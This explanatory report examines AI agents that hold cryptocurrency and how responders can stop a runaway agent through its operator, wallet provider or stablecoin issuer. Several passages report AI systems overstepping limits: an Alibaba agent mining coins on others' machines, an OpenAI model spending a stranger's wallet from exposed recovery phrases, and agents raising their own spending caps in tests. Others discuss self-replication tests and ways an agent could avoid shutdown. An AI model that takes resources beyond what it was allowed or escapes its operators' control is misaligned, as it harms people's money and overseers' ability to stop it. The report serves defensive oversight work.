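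3. Smart contracts pay automatically when their conditions are met, so strangers can work for an agent or sell to it without trusting it or knowing what it is.
4. AI agents make mistakes, can pursue goals that nobody intended, and can operate in very large numbers.

The paper concludes that agents with crypto can do harm that is unusually hard to detect, stop or undo, and that can spread into the physical world through the people the agents pay. It calls the dangers from its first three premises autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

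Their running example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can take the contract down, investigators cannot tell who made it, and the agent can use the proceeds to hire help. Even if someone manages to switch the agent off, the contract can keep collecting money from new victims.

Marino and Juels use the fourth premise to answer an objection they raise themselves, that pyramid schemes and thefts are old blockchain problems and it makes little difference whether a person or a program commits them. They reply that agents add scale, error and a tendency to acquire resources in pursuit of other goals. This is persuasive for the Alibaba agent, since a human employee who had been told to do something else would rarely start mining coins for the company's project. It is less persuasive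 for AIXBT, because thieves often steal ether from people too, and those victims cannot get it back either.

Marino and Juels also list gaps in the other premises. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers keep some control, and the public ledger sometimes helps investigators identify who is behind an address. Ethereum's community has rolled back transactions at least once, and some smart contracts have an "escape hatch" that lets somebody shut them down. Marino and Juels accept that these gaps make the harms milder, and most of their proposed defences depend on the gaps. They suggest spending caps for agents, wallets that need a human signature as well as the agent's, kill switches in the contracts that agents launch, and proof of human approval for unusual payments. They also allow that AI safety may prove manageable, which would make agents with crypto less alarming.

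The cases support the premise that transfers are irreversible. No bank was involved that could have recalled the $450,000 from Lobstar Wilde's recipient. The premise that transfers cannot be halted is weaker, since people could have stopped Truth Terminal's payments by declining to sign, and an operator can build the same check into any agent's wallet. Marino and Juels themselves propose a second, human signature, which resembles the arrangement All Global News describes for Truth Terminal.

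Little can be learned about anonymity from these cases, because only agents that people can identify end up in such a list. All four had a public name or a known developer. A stolen agent trading quietly from an unlabelled address would not have made the news, so the lack of reports doesn't show that there are no such agents. In the Truth Terminal case, blockchains did hide the identities of GOAT's creator and the buyer of the Fartcoin.

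The incidents provide almost no evidence about smart contracts, since no agent in them used one to recruit a supplier. Marino and Juels also worry about sellers of computing power who don't know that their customer is an AI agent. Something close to this has happened, but with an ordinary payment rather than a smart contract.

In February 2026 the bitcoin developer Roland Bewick announced that his agent, Molty21, had set up a second agent, AuTomek. According to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*, Molty21 used a bitcoin wallet to rent a virtual server and then buy credits for using an AI model. AuTomek began marketing for Alby, the maker of the wallet. The company that sold the credits called it the first documented case of an AI agent buying from it autonomously. Bewick presents this as proof that bots can multiply "without human intervention",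 but the claim is his own and advertises the wallet. He had also provided the first agent, its money and presumably its general purpose. The purchases are plausible, and they matter here because two companies supplied an AI agent with a server and a model in exchange for bitcoin.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Some companies use the prospect that worries Marino and Juels as a selling point, claiming that an agent can survive by itself if it can earn and spend. Allen and colleagues call this a common misconception about crypto and AI. Ari Juels, one of the two who raised the concern, edited their survey with Giulia Fanti.

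The reply depends on two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, a system is autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, which Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use the word for programs that resist tampering, censorship and shutdown, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Many agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but a wallet doesn't add to it, because having money does not make a model more capable. A wallet doesn't add execution autonomy either, because the server's administrator can still switch the agent off. It does provide automation, by letting the agent pay without a human approving each payment.

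Allen and colleagues add that automated payments do not need a blockchain, since AI agents can use, and have used, conventional financial systems through software. Blockchains do have one advantage for an agent, which is that the payment network treats its transactions the same as a person's. The survey argues that this equal treatment does not establish that the agent is independent.

Truth Terminal strongly supports the reply. Protos notes that Ayrey could modify the bot's code or terminate it at any moment, and $43 million in tokens did not prevent that. The Alibaba agent, which was mining on other people's machines, could also be stopped. In both cases the people in charge knew where the software was running and wanted to be able to stop it.

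Molty21's purchase is a harder test of Allen and colleagues' point that someone can switch off the machine an agent runs on. The hosting company can still switch off the rented server, but it may not know that an AI agent is using it, let alone that anyone wants the agent stopped. Bewick does know, but would need access to the server or the company's cooperation. If an agent moved between hosts without its operator's knowledge, Allen and colleagues' point would still be correct but of little help until somebody found the machine. In an emergency, the difficulty may be finding out who can switch it off.

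An agent that pays for an AI model also depends on the company that runs it. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that the developer Sigil Wen claimed to have created the first AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention. His system, Conway Terminal, uses x402 for payments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that lengthening the distance between humans and AI is bad for the world. He also pointed out that highly centralized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the models behind such "sovereign" agents.

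Buterin's second objection applies to any agent that must send its requests to one of those companies, which could refuse to serve it. It applies less to an agent built on a model anyone can download, like the Llama model in Truth Terminal. Such an agent needs only a computer powerful enough to run the model, so losing access to an AI company would not stop it, although the computer's host could still shut it down.

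Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building crypto agents, and the blockchain network Oasis, which lets developers run agents inside sealed hardware spread across a network, so an agent might not have a single host. Sealed hardware is designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. The owner can still unplug the machine, but that may not end a program that the network can run elsewhere. Allen and colleagues also warn in their summary that combining agents with decentralization and cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents", though they treat the question of which such threats are realistic as unsettled.

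The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Allen and colleagues are right that a wallet alone does not free an agent from the people who run its servers, and people ran the servers for every agent described above that held or sought crypto. But shutting an agent down does not recover money it has already spent, as Marino and Juels point out. If AIXBT's operators had shut it down a minute after the theft, the attacker would still have had the ether.

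Shutting down a server also leaves the agent's remaining money available to anyone with a copy of the key, including another copy of the agent. Responders therefore have to deal with both the address and the software, which may be able to earn more if only the address is blocked.

### Testing whether models can get money and computers

Safety researchers test for these abilities because an agent that could pay for its own computing might keep running after its operator tried to stop it. Marino and Juels want testers to go further and treat access to crypto as a dangerous capability in itself, because crypto converts so easily into other resources. Truth Terminal fits this argument poorly. Its wallet started empty, and people sent it money because they found its posts funny or hoped to profit from them. The ability to persuade people to send money looks more valuable than access to a wallet.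 Kevin Munger, a political scientist who spoke to Walker, expects people to use AI tools to persuade others to send money, which would go to the tools' owners.

Marino and Juels mention that self-replication tests, including early ones on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. This is a weak measure of danger, since creating an address is free and requires no permission. Getting money into the wallet and finding a seller who will accept it are much harder.

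*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the whole process with 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of a protected system, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. It grouped the tasks into 20 families and tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest version of each.

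The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they were improving quickly. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they had trouble passing financial companies' identity checks and building an installation that would last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025 and newer models are considerably more capable, so nobody should rely on those weaknesses now.

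Allowing ten attempts also makes more sense for tasks an agent can retry after failing, such as renting a server, than for sending money. An agent that sends thousands of times the amount it intended, as Lobstar Wilde did, may have no money left for another try.

Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*, reports a more recent incident in which an OpenAI research model ran out of money and used someone else's wallet. The model used recovery phrases that others had left exposed in public. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which wallet software can recreate a private key. The funds were on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins are not meant to have any value, so the owner probably lost nothing of worth.

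However, a signature made with a borrowed key is as valid on Ethereum's main network as on Sepolia. A freeze on the address OpenAI had assigned to the model, or a refusal to sign by its keyholder, would not have affected the money the model actually used.

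## Finding an agent's wallet and stopping it through whoever holds the key

The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test funds used an address that nobody had assigned to it. Anyone who wants to cut an agent off from its money therefore has to learn which addresses it can spend from and who can sign for each one, because that determines whom to contact. There are four common signing arrangements, and some products combine two.

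### The operator holds the key

Some companies create wallets for their own software and keep the power to sign transactions. Circle sells tools for this under the name developer-controlled wallets. It splits each private key into two shares, and the computers that hold them produce a signature together without assembling the whole key, a technique called multi-party computation. The operator can have Circle host both shares, host one and leave the other to Circle, or host both itself. In the last case, Circle cannot block a transaction by refusing to sign.

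Even when Circle hosts both key shares, which is the default, signing requires an "entity secret" that only the operator has. Once the operator can reach its own server, it can stop payments by replacing this secret or, if it hosts a share, by shutting down the program that must authorize each signature.

One entity secret covers the operator's whole Circle account, so replacing it interrupts every wallet there. Cancelling an API key, the code that identifies a piece of software to Circle, may not stop an agent that has the entity secret. The secret is not tied to any one API key, so the agent needs only another key to carry on.

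All of this assumes that the operator can be reached and wants the agent stopped. If the operator is missing or hostile, Circle can still refuse to sign when it hosts a key share. When it hosts none, no wallet company is involved.

### A provider holds the key

Coinbase and Circle both sell wallets made for agents. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a command-line program that lets an agent hold USDC, pay x402 sellers and swap tokens. The agent's session begins with a code that Coinbase emails, and the private key stays in Coinbase's infrastructure. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* adds that the key never reaches the AI model or its prompt. Coinbase calls the wallet "self-custody", which could mislead a responder, because Coinbase screens transfers before submitting them and can block them.

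Circle (2026) introduced its agent wallets in May 2026. They also use two key shares, and Circle hosts both, but only a logged-in user can use the shares. Under Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026), Circle cannot move a user's money by itself, or cancel or reverse a transaction for the user. It can reject or delay requests, impose temporary holds and suspend a user without notice. The terms also state that blocking addresses does not let Circle "seize or freeze" what is in the wallet. These terms describe Circle's powers as a wallet company, which are separate from its power as issuer to freeze USDC.

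Once a provider decides to refuse an agent's requests, it can block the next one, but persuading the provider takes longer. Circle accepts no duty to watch for abnormal behaviour, so somebody else has to report the problem and supply the wallet's address or the login.

The person whose login the agent uses can also act, but logging out does little. Circle warns that it deletes the credentials stored on that machine without revoking the session on Circle's side. Circle's *How-to* gives the session length as 28 days, while some guides still give the earlier figure of seven. Copied credentials may therefore keep working for up to four weeks after the operator believes the agent has lost access.

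Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC* says that Circle's program has no single off switch and advises tightening the spending rules before ending the session. That order makes sense because the operator needs a working session to change the rules. An operator who cannot get a quick answer from Circle should take both steps and keep asking Circle to suspend the user.

Sessions at other providers are shorter or narrower. For wallets whose users log in, Coinbase issues access tokens that last 15 minutes and renews them automatically for up to seven days. If someone blocks only the renewal, the current token can keep working for up to 15 minutes. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) describes a session that a person limits in advance to certain actions and an expiry time, and can revoke instantly. This is the vendor's account of its own product, but the design lets a responder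 cut off access by cancelling a single session, which Circle's does not.

A provider's refusal to sign stops an agent only while nobody else has the key. Coinbase's *Import & Export* explains how a developer can export a private key using an API key with export permission. Cobo, another wallet company, warns that an exported key gives anyone who has it "full, unilateral control" of the money. Whether anyone has exported the key is therefore one of the first questions to ask a provider or developer. If the answer is yes, or nobody knows, the responder should assume that the agent can sign without the provider.

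An agent may also hold money outside its own address. Circle's customers can deposit USDC in Gateway, a smart contract they can use to make very small payments, and Circle reports that balance separately from the wallet's. A responder who checks only the wallet's balance will underestimate how many days the agent can keep paying its costs.

### The agent's own machine holds the key

Circle's command-line program can also use a key that the user imports and that the program stores in a folder on the user's machine. Circle warns that its spending rules, sanctions screening and audit logs do not apply to these imported wallets. Circle can therefore refuse to sign for some agents that use its program, but not for agents that use imported keys.

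This arrangement predates wallets designed for agents, and developers still have reasons to choose it. Circle argues, in promoting its own product, that developers without such a wallet may resort to writing private keys into their code. In *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) find that agents that trade or check contracts often need access to users' private keys, which makes the agents attractive targets.

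Nobody can refuse to sign when the key is in a file on the agent's machine. Whoever controls the machine can delete the file, but other copies may remain. An operator who has a copy can transfer the balance to an address whose key the agent has never had, but must do so before the agent spends the money, and the agent can pay within a second. The agent can also spend anything that arrives at the old address afterwards. If the operator has no copy, or is the problem, the responder can't stop the agent through the wallet and has to turn to the issuer, the exchanges and the machine's host.

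### A secure enclave holds the key

A secure enclave is the kind of sealed hardware described earlier, whose owner cannot see what runs inside. Allen and colleagues call it a "black box". Coinbase uses enclaves from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to generate keys and sign. According to Coinbase's *Security*, they have no permanent storage, no connection to outside networks and no way to log in, so even an administrator cannot get in. AWS describes the keys as isolated even from Coinbase's infrastructure.

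Coinbase can stop a wallet even though it cannot read the key, because the enclave signs only the requests that reach it and Coinbase can decline to pass them on. Coinbase first authenticates each request with a wallet secret that belongs to the developer, who can replace it. For a responder, the wallet works like any other provider-held wallet.

An agent whose own program runs inside an enclave would be much harder to stop. If that program chooses the payments and signs them, there is no outside signer who could refuse a payment. Turning off the machine might not destroy the key if the developer had arranged for an encrypted copy that another enclave could open. A responder would have to read the program's code, if it is public, to learn whether it accepts a stop command and from whom.

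| Arrangement | Who can stop payment | How fast | What to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: Circle's developer-controlled wallets | The operator, and Circle if it hosts a share | As soon as the operator reaches its server | The entity secret and the agent's API keys |
| Provider: Coinbase's and Circle's agent wallets | The provider, or the person whose login the agent uses | At the next request once the provider acts; a Circle session can otherwise last 28 days | The session on the provider's side, not just the login on one machine |
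| Agent's machine: a key imported into Circle's program | Nobody can refuse to sign | Only as fast as someone with the key can move the money | Nothing; every copy of the key stays valid |
| Enclave: Coinbase's server wallets | Coinbase and the developer | At the next request once either acts | The wallet secret and the agent's API keys |

### What caps, lists and approvals would stop

Providers let operators set rules in advance, which may already be limiting the agent when an emergency starts. The simplest rule is a spending cap. Coinbase offers caps per session and per transaction. Circle offers caps per transaction, day, week and month, and defaults to 100 USDC a month if the operator sets none.

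A cap slows an agent without stopping it. At three cents a request, $100 buys more than 3,300 requests. An agent with $1,000 and a cap of $100 a month can keep paying for ten months. It may be able to spend more each month if it has several wallets, since Circle allows each user five.

Caps also apply only to the tokens the provider counts. Circle's caps cover USDC and its euro stablecoin, EURC, but its agent wallets can also hold ether and other tokens. Such a cap would not have stopped either of the large losses described earlier, because AIXBT lost ether and Lobstar Wilde sent another token the cap doesn't cover. Coinbase's rules can limit ether, and its *Policy Engine* gives the example of a rule that accepts a transaction only if it sends at most one ether to a listed address. The one-ether limit alone would have blocked a single large theft from AIXBT but allowed a series of small ones.

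Circle does not guarantee that its spending caps will hold. Its terms mention software errors and requests that arrive at nearly the same time. They also say that a cap may not be enforceable when a transaction's amount can't be determined in advance, and that the user may only get a notice afterwards. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found in controlled experiments that agents could raise their own limits.

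A list of permitted recipients is stricter. AIXBT's attacker chose the address that received the ether, so a list without that address would have stopped the transfer. Such a list suits an agent that pays the same few suppliers, but it would make an agent that shops among unfamiliar x402 sellers nearly useless. That drawback doesn't matter in an emergency, when an operator can permit only an address of its own. Circle applies these lists one blockchain at a time, so the operator must repeat this on every network the agent uses.

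To change a Circle rule, the operator must remove the old rule and then set the new one, and each step requires a separate code sent by email. Between the two steps, the wallet falls back on the $100 default, and any list the operator removed no longer applies. Circle therefore tells users to record their rules before resetting them.

Permissions that the agent granted earlier can remain usable despite all of these rules. Many tokens let a holder authorize another address, called a spender, to withdraw up to a set amount later. Circle counts the full amount against the cap when the agent grants the permission, but its rules do not cancel existing permissions, which the spender can use without going through Circle. Cancelling one requires a new transaction signed with the agent's key, which is impossible once the provider refuses all signatures. The operator should therefore cancel the permissions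 first if they are large, but have the provider refuse signatures first if most of the money is in the wallet.

A person can approve each payment an agent makes, which helps only if the approver can read what the transaction does. Romandini and colleagues place this check in the software layer that connects the agent to the blockchain. Most agent wallets instead have a person approve a set of rules once and let the agent pay within them. Circle warns in its terms that automated payments may run without further confirmation. Approving rules once takes the operator far less time, but it stops only the problems that person foresaw.

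It also matters where a check runs. Romandini and colleagues describe how ElizaOS, a toolkit for building crypto agents, scores proposed transactions and blocks those below a threshold. That check is part of the agent's software, so it can catch mistakes but offers little protection once somebody has taken over the software or copied the key. A provider's check runs on the provider's computers, where the agent cannot edit it.

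### Tying an address to an agent

None of this helps until somebody knows which address belongs to the agent. That knowledge has four main sources, which differ in what they can prove.

**Provider records** are the most direct source. A wallet company can look up which account controls an address and which other addresses the account has. These records reliably identify the login but are much weaker evidence of who or what was using it. Circle does not verify agents, does not distinguish their requests from a person's, and cannot tell whether somebody with valid credentials had permission to use them. If a thief took over an agent's session, the records would point to the rightful operator.

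**Sellers' payment logs** link a wallet address to behaviour. An x402 seller receives a web request with a signed authorization, so its server can record the paying address, the time, the page requested and the request's IP address. The signature proves that the buyer had the key. The IP address is weaker evidence because it may belong to a cloud company with many customers, although that company may know which customer was using it and can shut down the server. A business that sells access to an AI model may also have the text of the agent's requests, which could identify the agent much better than its payments do.

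**Public registries** rely on owners to list their agents voluntarily. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, and other registries hold feedback and the results of checks on its work. An entry can include a payment address, and an owner must sign to prove control of a new address before listing it. A listed address is therefore good evidence that the entry's owner controlled its key at the time of listing. It does not prove that an AI is using the address, or that the agent has no others. A stolen agent is unlikely to update its entry.

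An investigator can trace funds on the public ledger without anyone's cooperation. The investigator starts from one known address and follows the money in both directions, looking for a common source of funds or for addresses that always act together. Traditionally, one clue is who sent a new address the ether it needs for fees. Agent wallets often lack this clue, because Circle pays the fees for its agent wallets up to a limit, and in x402 the facilitator pays them.

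Nobody seems to have published an error rate for tracing AI agents. Ling and colleagues' study of x402 illustrates the difficulty, since its method could not distinguish a company that funds its customers' wallets from one operator with many wallets. The evidence of a single operator was stronger for the wallets that paid lnpay, because nearly all the money went back to the person who had supplied it. Before treating a group of addresses as one agent, a responder should look for money that returns to its source or a provider's record that confirms the link. If the addresses share only a source of funds, the responder has reason to ask the provider about them but little reason to block anyone.

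These sources work best together. A seller's log can supply an address, the ledger can show that the address received its money from a wallet company, and the company can name the account and its other wallets. Each step requires an answer from a different organization, so the last may take days even when the first takes minutes.

### Why a list of addresses goes out of date

Creating an address is free and leaves no trace, because the software does it without sending anything to the network. The address appears on the ledger only when somebody first uses it. A list of an agent's addresses therefore includes only those that somebody had noticed by the time it was made.

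An agent can create a new address after a responder has listed the others. If money moves from a listed address to the new one, anyone watching the ledger can see the transfer and add the new address. If a customer or donor pays the new address directly, the ledger shows no connection with the others, so the list looks complete while the agent still has money to spend. Responders should date every list, watch the known addresses for outgoing transfers, and check again before declaring that an agent has no money left.

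Wallet software commonly derives many private keys from one recovery phrase, so a responder who obtains the phrase can compute the same addresses, including some that the agent has not used yet. Provider-held wallets are harder to create in large numbers. Circle, for example, limits each user to five and does not let anyone delete them, so the list under a given login should stay complete. Blocking the login also covers wallets the responder doesn't know about, so responders have good reason to ask the provider to act on the account as well as the address.

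### One wallet, one customer or the whole product

A responder who has found the right provider still has to decide how many wallets to ask it to stop. Stopping one wallet does the least harm to other people but is the most likely to fail to stop the agent. The agent may have up to four more wallets under the same Circle login, and at Coinbase a rule against a single wallet may not work. Coinbase customers group their wallets into projects and can set rules for a project or for one account within it. According to Coinbase, if a project rule accepts a request, an account rule that would reject it has no effect. The customer must then change the project's rule, which affects every wallet in the project.

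A rule also applies only to the operations listed in it. Coinbase lists ten operations for wallets that software controls, including signing a transaction, sending one, and signing the kind of structured message that x402 uses on Base. According to Coinbase's June 2026 documentation, any request that matched no rule was rejected. By November, Coinbase accepted such a request if no rule at either level covered that operation. A customer who relies on the older description and blocks only ordinary transactions could leave x402 payments running.

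Stopping one customer closes these gaps, and it is usually the better request when a single agent is out of control. Circle can suspend the user, or the customer can replace its secrets. Stopping a person with one agent harms almost no one else, but stopping a company that runs wallets for thousands of its own users stops all of them. Coinbase offers only project-wide rules for wallets that end users log in to. The responder should ask how many other people depend on the account before asking for it to be closed. Issuers have frozen the wrong businesses, and a wallet company working from a wrong address could do the same.

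Circle also reserves the right to suspend its entire agent platform at any time, for any reason and without notice. A suspension would cut every customer's agent off from its wallet, including agents in the middle of a purchase or trade, and the sellers they pay would lose income. Because Circle hosts both key shares, customers could not sign transactions with their own money through the platform until service resumed. They could expect little compensation, since the terms limit Circle's total liability to $250.

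A product-wide suspension might still be justified if many agents were misbehaving at once, or if one dangerous agent was known to use the product and nobody could identify its account. But it would miss agents with exported or imported keys, which are the ones a provider has least power over. If the aim is to stop one agent whose address is already known, suspending the whole product adds little to suspending that customer, and an issuer's freeze on the address would cover stablecoins that the wallet company can't block.

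## How Tether and Circle freeze an address, and on whose order

An issuer can freeze an address no matter who holds the key. An agent with its key in a text file can still sign transfers of the frozen token, but they will all fail. Tether and Circle keep separate lists of frozen addresses, and their contracts differ in ways that matter in an emergency.

### USDT: freeze, burn and reissue

The USDT contract on Ethereum gives its special powers to one address, the owner, which Tether controls. In the source code, which Alchemy publishes, the owner freezes an address by calling a function named addBlackList, which marks the address as blacklisted and records this publicly on the ledger. Any later transfer of USDT out of the address fails, including withdrawals by spenders the agent approved earlier, which a wallet company could not have stopped by refusing to sign.

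Anyone can query the contract to see whether an address is on the list. A responder should do this instead of relying on an email confirming the freeze.

Several Tether officials must sign each freeze, because the USDT contract's owner is a multi-signature wallet, which needs approval from enough of its keyholders to act. According to BlockSec, which sells address-screening tools, this causes a delay on Tron, the blockchain that carries more than half of all USDT. One signer submits the freeze, which anyone can see on the ledger, and it takes effect when another signer confirms it. The gap has sometimes lasted 44 minutes. An agent can pay in under a second, so a responder should ask Tether to have the second signer ready before the first submits the freeze.

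Tether, like Circle, keeps a separate blacklist on each blockchain. According to BlockSec's *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026), a freeze on Tron does not affect the same holder's USDT on Ethereum. A request to Tether should therefore give the network and address of every balance the responder knows about.

A frozen Ethereum address can still receive USDT, because the code checks only whether the sender is on the blacklist. BlockSec's report on 2025 gets this wrong, but its later guide corrects the error for Ethereum. BlockSec describes the Tron contract as having the same design, so frozen addresses there can probably receive USDT too. Money that arrives is stuck, which hurts the sender without helping the agent. If the agent has known customers who pay in USDT, somebody should warn them.

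Tether removes frozen tokens by calling destroyBlackFunds, which works only on a blacklisted address. The function sets the address's balance to zero and reduces the total supply of USDT by the same amount. Tether can then create the same number of new tokens with the issue function, which credits them to the owner address. From there, it can send them to a victim or a government agency in an ordinary transfer. According to BlockSec, the process from freeze to reissue usually takes six to eighteen months in civil forfeiture cases. The code does not require a court order for any of these steps.

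### USDC: a freeze that binds Circle too

Circle gives a role called the blacklister the power to freeze addresses. Circle's *FiatTokenV2_2.sol* (2023), the code for version 2.2 of the USDC contract, stores each address's balance and freeze status in one 256-bit number. The lowest 255 bits hold the balance. When the blacklister freezes an address, the highest bit changes from 0 to 1 and the balance stays the same.

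The contract rejects any change to the balance of an address with that bit set, so a frozen address cannot send or receive USDC, and Circle cannot remove its tokens. Companies permitted to create USDC can destroy only tokens they own. BlockSec's statement that Circle has burn functions "equivalent" to Tether's does not match this code.

In November 2026 US prosecutors asked a court for $1.1 billion in USDC that Circle had frozen after thieves robbed the exchange Binance. According to their complaint, quoted in *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026), Circle "does not have the technical ability to transfer" the tokens, which is consistent with the code. Circle has instead agreed to create replacement USDC for the government if the court orders forfeiture. The old tokens would remain on the ledger, and Circle would have to keep them frozen permanently so that two tokens don't have a claim on the same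 dollar. Circle could also upgrade the contract to allow it to burn the old tokens, but the agreement does not depend on that.

Circle can also pause the whole contract on a blockchain, which stops every USDC transfer there, not just one agent's. It can still add addresses to the blacklist during the pause. Circle reserves the pause for a serious bug or a stolen administrative key.

| Question | USDT on Ethereum | USDC |
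|---|---|---|
| Can a frozen address send? | No | No |
| Can it receive? | Yes, but the money is stuck | No; the payment fails and the payer keeps the money |
| Can the issuer destroy the frozen tokens? | Yes | Not with the current code |
| How can a victim or government get the value? | Tether burns the tokens and issues new ones | Circle issues replacements or pays dollars, and the old tokens stay frozen |

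### A payment the agent signed before the freeze

Circle's freeze stops x402 payments that the agent signed before the freeze but that reach the USDC contract after it, because the function that carries out these payments checks the payer's and seller's addresses when it runs. A wallet company's refusal to sign does not stop payments the agent has already signed.

x402's *Exact Scheme* has the facilitator simulate this function before calling it, and a freeze that arrives between the two steps still stops the payment. An agent that sells through x402 also stops earning USDC at a frozen address, since a payment to it fails the same check.

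An unused authorization remains valid until the expiry time its signer chose, so the payment can still go through if Circle lifts the freeze before then. Anyone asking Circle to lift a freeze should first check that the agent has not signed authorizations that last for weeks. The keyholder can cancel an unused authorization, but only with another signature.

The USDT contract on Ethereum has no function for signed authorizations, so x402 payments in USDT there have to go through Permit2. A freeze also stops these payments, because Permit2 withdraws the tokens as a spender.

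### Tether acts on requests, Circle on orders

Tether does not publish a step-by-step policy for freezes, but BlockSec has reconstructed one from the company's statements and behaviour. Tether most often freezes an address at the request of the police or another agency. It checks that the request is genuine and cites legal grounds, but usually does not ask for a court order. In urgent cases it has acted on an informal email, with the formal papers to follow. It now works with more than 360 agencies in 73 countries, according to The Paypers (2026), and the FBI and the US Secret Service have access to its platform. An American responder will probably get a freeze soonest through one of those two.

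Tether also freezes addresses on OFAC's sanctions list without waiting for a request. It adopted this policy in December 2023, starting with the 161 addresses then on the list. In August 2022 it had declined to freeze the addresses of Tornado Cash, a sanctioned service (Schwartz 2022, *Tether ignores Treasury's sanction of Tornado Cash*). In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses one day before OFAC listed them as belonging to Iran's central bank, and in July it froze four more addresses within hours of their listing.

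Finally, Tether freezes addresses that its own monitoring or its partners flag. BlockSec believes that most frozen addresses fall into this group, because the total far exceeds any published count of official requests. The inference is weak, since one request can name many addresses. By BlockSec's figures, Tether handled more than 900 police requests over three years and froze 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025. An average of about eight addresses per request would account for all of them. By the end of October 2026, Tether had frozen more than 3,590 addresses for the FBI, the Secret Service and the Justice Department alone.

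Circle's rule is narrower than Tether's. As of April 2024, its written policy was to freeze an address only to comply with a law, regulation or legal order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle, or to counter a threat to the stablecoin network itself, such as the theft of a key that can create USDC. Circle alone decides whether there is such a threat. It also reserves the right to object to an order that would freeze an address where a platform pools many customers' money. An agent's USDC at an exchange is likely to be in that kind of address, so a responder would do better to ask the exchange.

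Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described the rule somewhat more loosely in Seoul in April 2026, telling reporters that Circle can freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts" (PYMNTS, *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks*, 2026). A direction from law enforcement may fall short of a legal order. Allaire was answering critics who asked why Circle had let about $230 million in USDC move for hours after that month's theft from Drift Protocol.

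Six months later Circle acted faster than its policy seems to require. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that both issuers froze stolen tokens at the request of Binance and the US government. Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack* describes Circle's freeze as voluntary, and a court issued a restraining order only on 12 November, two weeks after the theft. Circle may now treat an urgent government request as enough to freeze tokens, or it may have made an exception for one of the largest thefts on record. A responder dealing with a single misbehaving agent should not count on the same treatment.

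### Should an issuer wait for a judge?

The main argument for Tether's practice is speed. Weeks and Kharif observe that Circle's method was so slow that a judge's decision could come too late to matter. An agent could spend all its money while a lawyer is drafting the application. A freeze can also be undone. In August 2021 Tether froze 33.4 million USDT after a theft from Poly Network, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, and released it fifteen days later, after the attacker had returned the rest. If Tether had waited and its suspicion of the address had been right, the money would have been gone.

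Issuers know very little about the people whose addresses they freeze. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, point out that issuers generally defer to the agency requesting a freeze and do not know the basis for its request. Investigators may have followed money through as many as twenty transfers, and often cannot or do not separate criminals from people who received the tokens innocently. The holder then has to prove that the money is clean, whereas the government would ordinarily have to persuade a judge first. These lawyers have a financial interest because they represent people whose money is frozen, but they describe the procedure accurately. An impostor could also send an urgent email requesting a freeze, and someone with a grudge could try to have a rival's agent frozen.

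Circle's rule also lets holders predict when Circle will freeze an address, and it lowers the risk of a lawsuit from someone whose address Circle froze wrongly. But a judge's approval does not guarantee that the address is the right one. In 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a sealed civil case in New York, and one turned out to be a blockchain bridge, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*.

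For a runaway agent at a known address, I think Tether's practice is the better starting point, because the harm from a wrong freeze is usually temporary, unlike the harm from a late one. Its weakness is that Tether can hold tokens indefinitely, or burn them, without going before a judge. The Binance case followed a better sequence, with an immediate freeze and a court's restraining order two weeks later. A rule that released the tokens unless a court confirmed the freeze within a fixed period would keep most of the speed and give the holder a hearing.

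### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins, became law on 18 July 2025 and begins to turn these choices into legal duties. According to the legal guide *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, issuers must be technically able to seize, freeze or burn their tokens when the law requires it, and must comply with lawful orders to do so.

The Act defines a lawful order as one from a court of competent jurisdiction or from a federal agency acting within its powers. The order must do three things:

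- require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins that it issued
- specify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity"
- be open to review or appeal

The definition sets out when an issuer must act, but it does not by itself stop an issuer from freezing an address sooner. The lawyers writing on Mondaq think the Act has reinforced voluntary freezes.

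The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, eighteen months after it became law, unless federal regulators issue final rules before 20 September 2026, in which case it takes effect 120 days after they do. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a proposal with comments due by 1 May 2026. Until the Act takes effect, an issuer's duty to obey a warrant or court order comes from ordinary law.

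The Act applies less directly to Tether because it is a foreign company. BlockSec writes that foreign issuers must register with the same office and show that they can comply with American orders, and gives mid-2028 as the deadline for full compliance. That appears to be when exchanges and similar companies in the United States must stop offering stablecoins from issuers that do not meet the Act's conditions.

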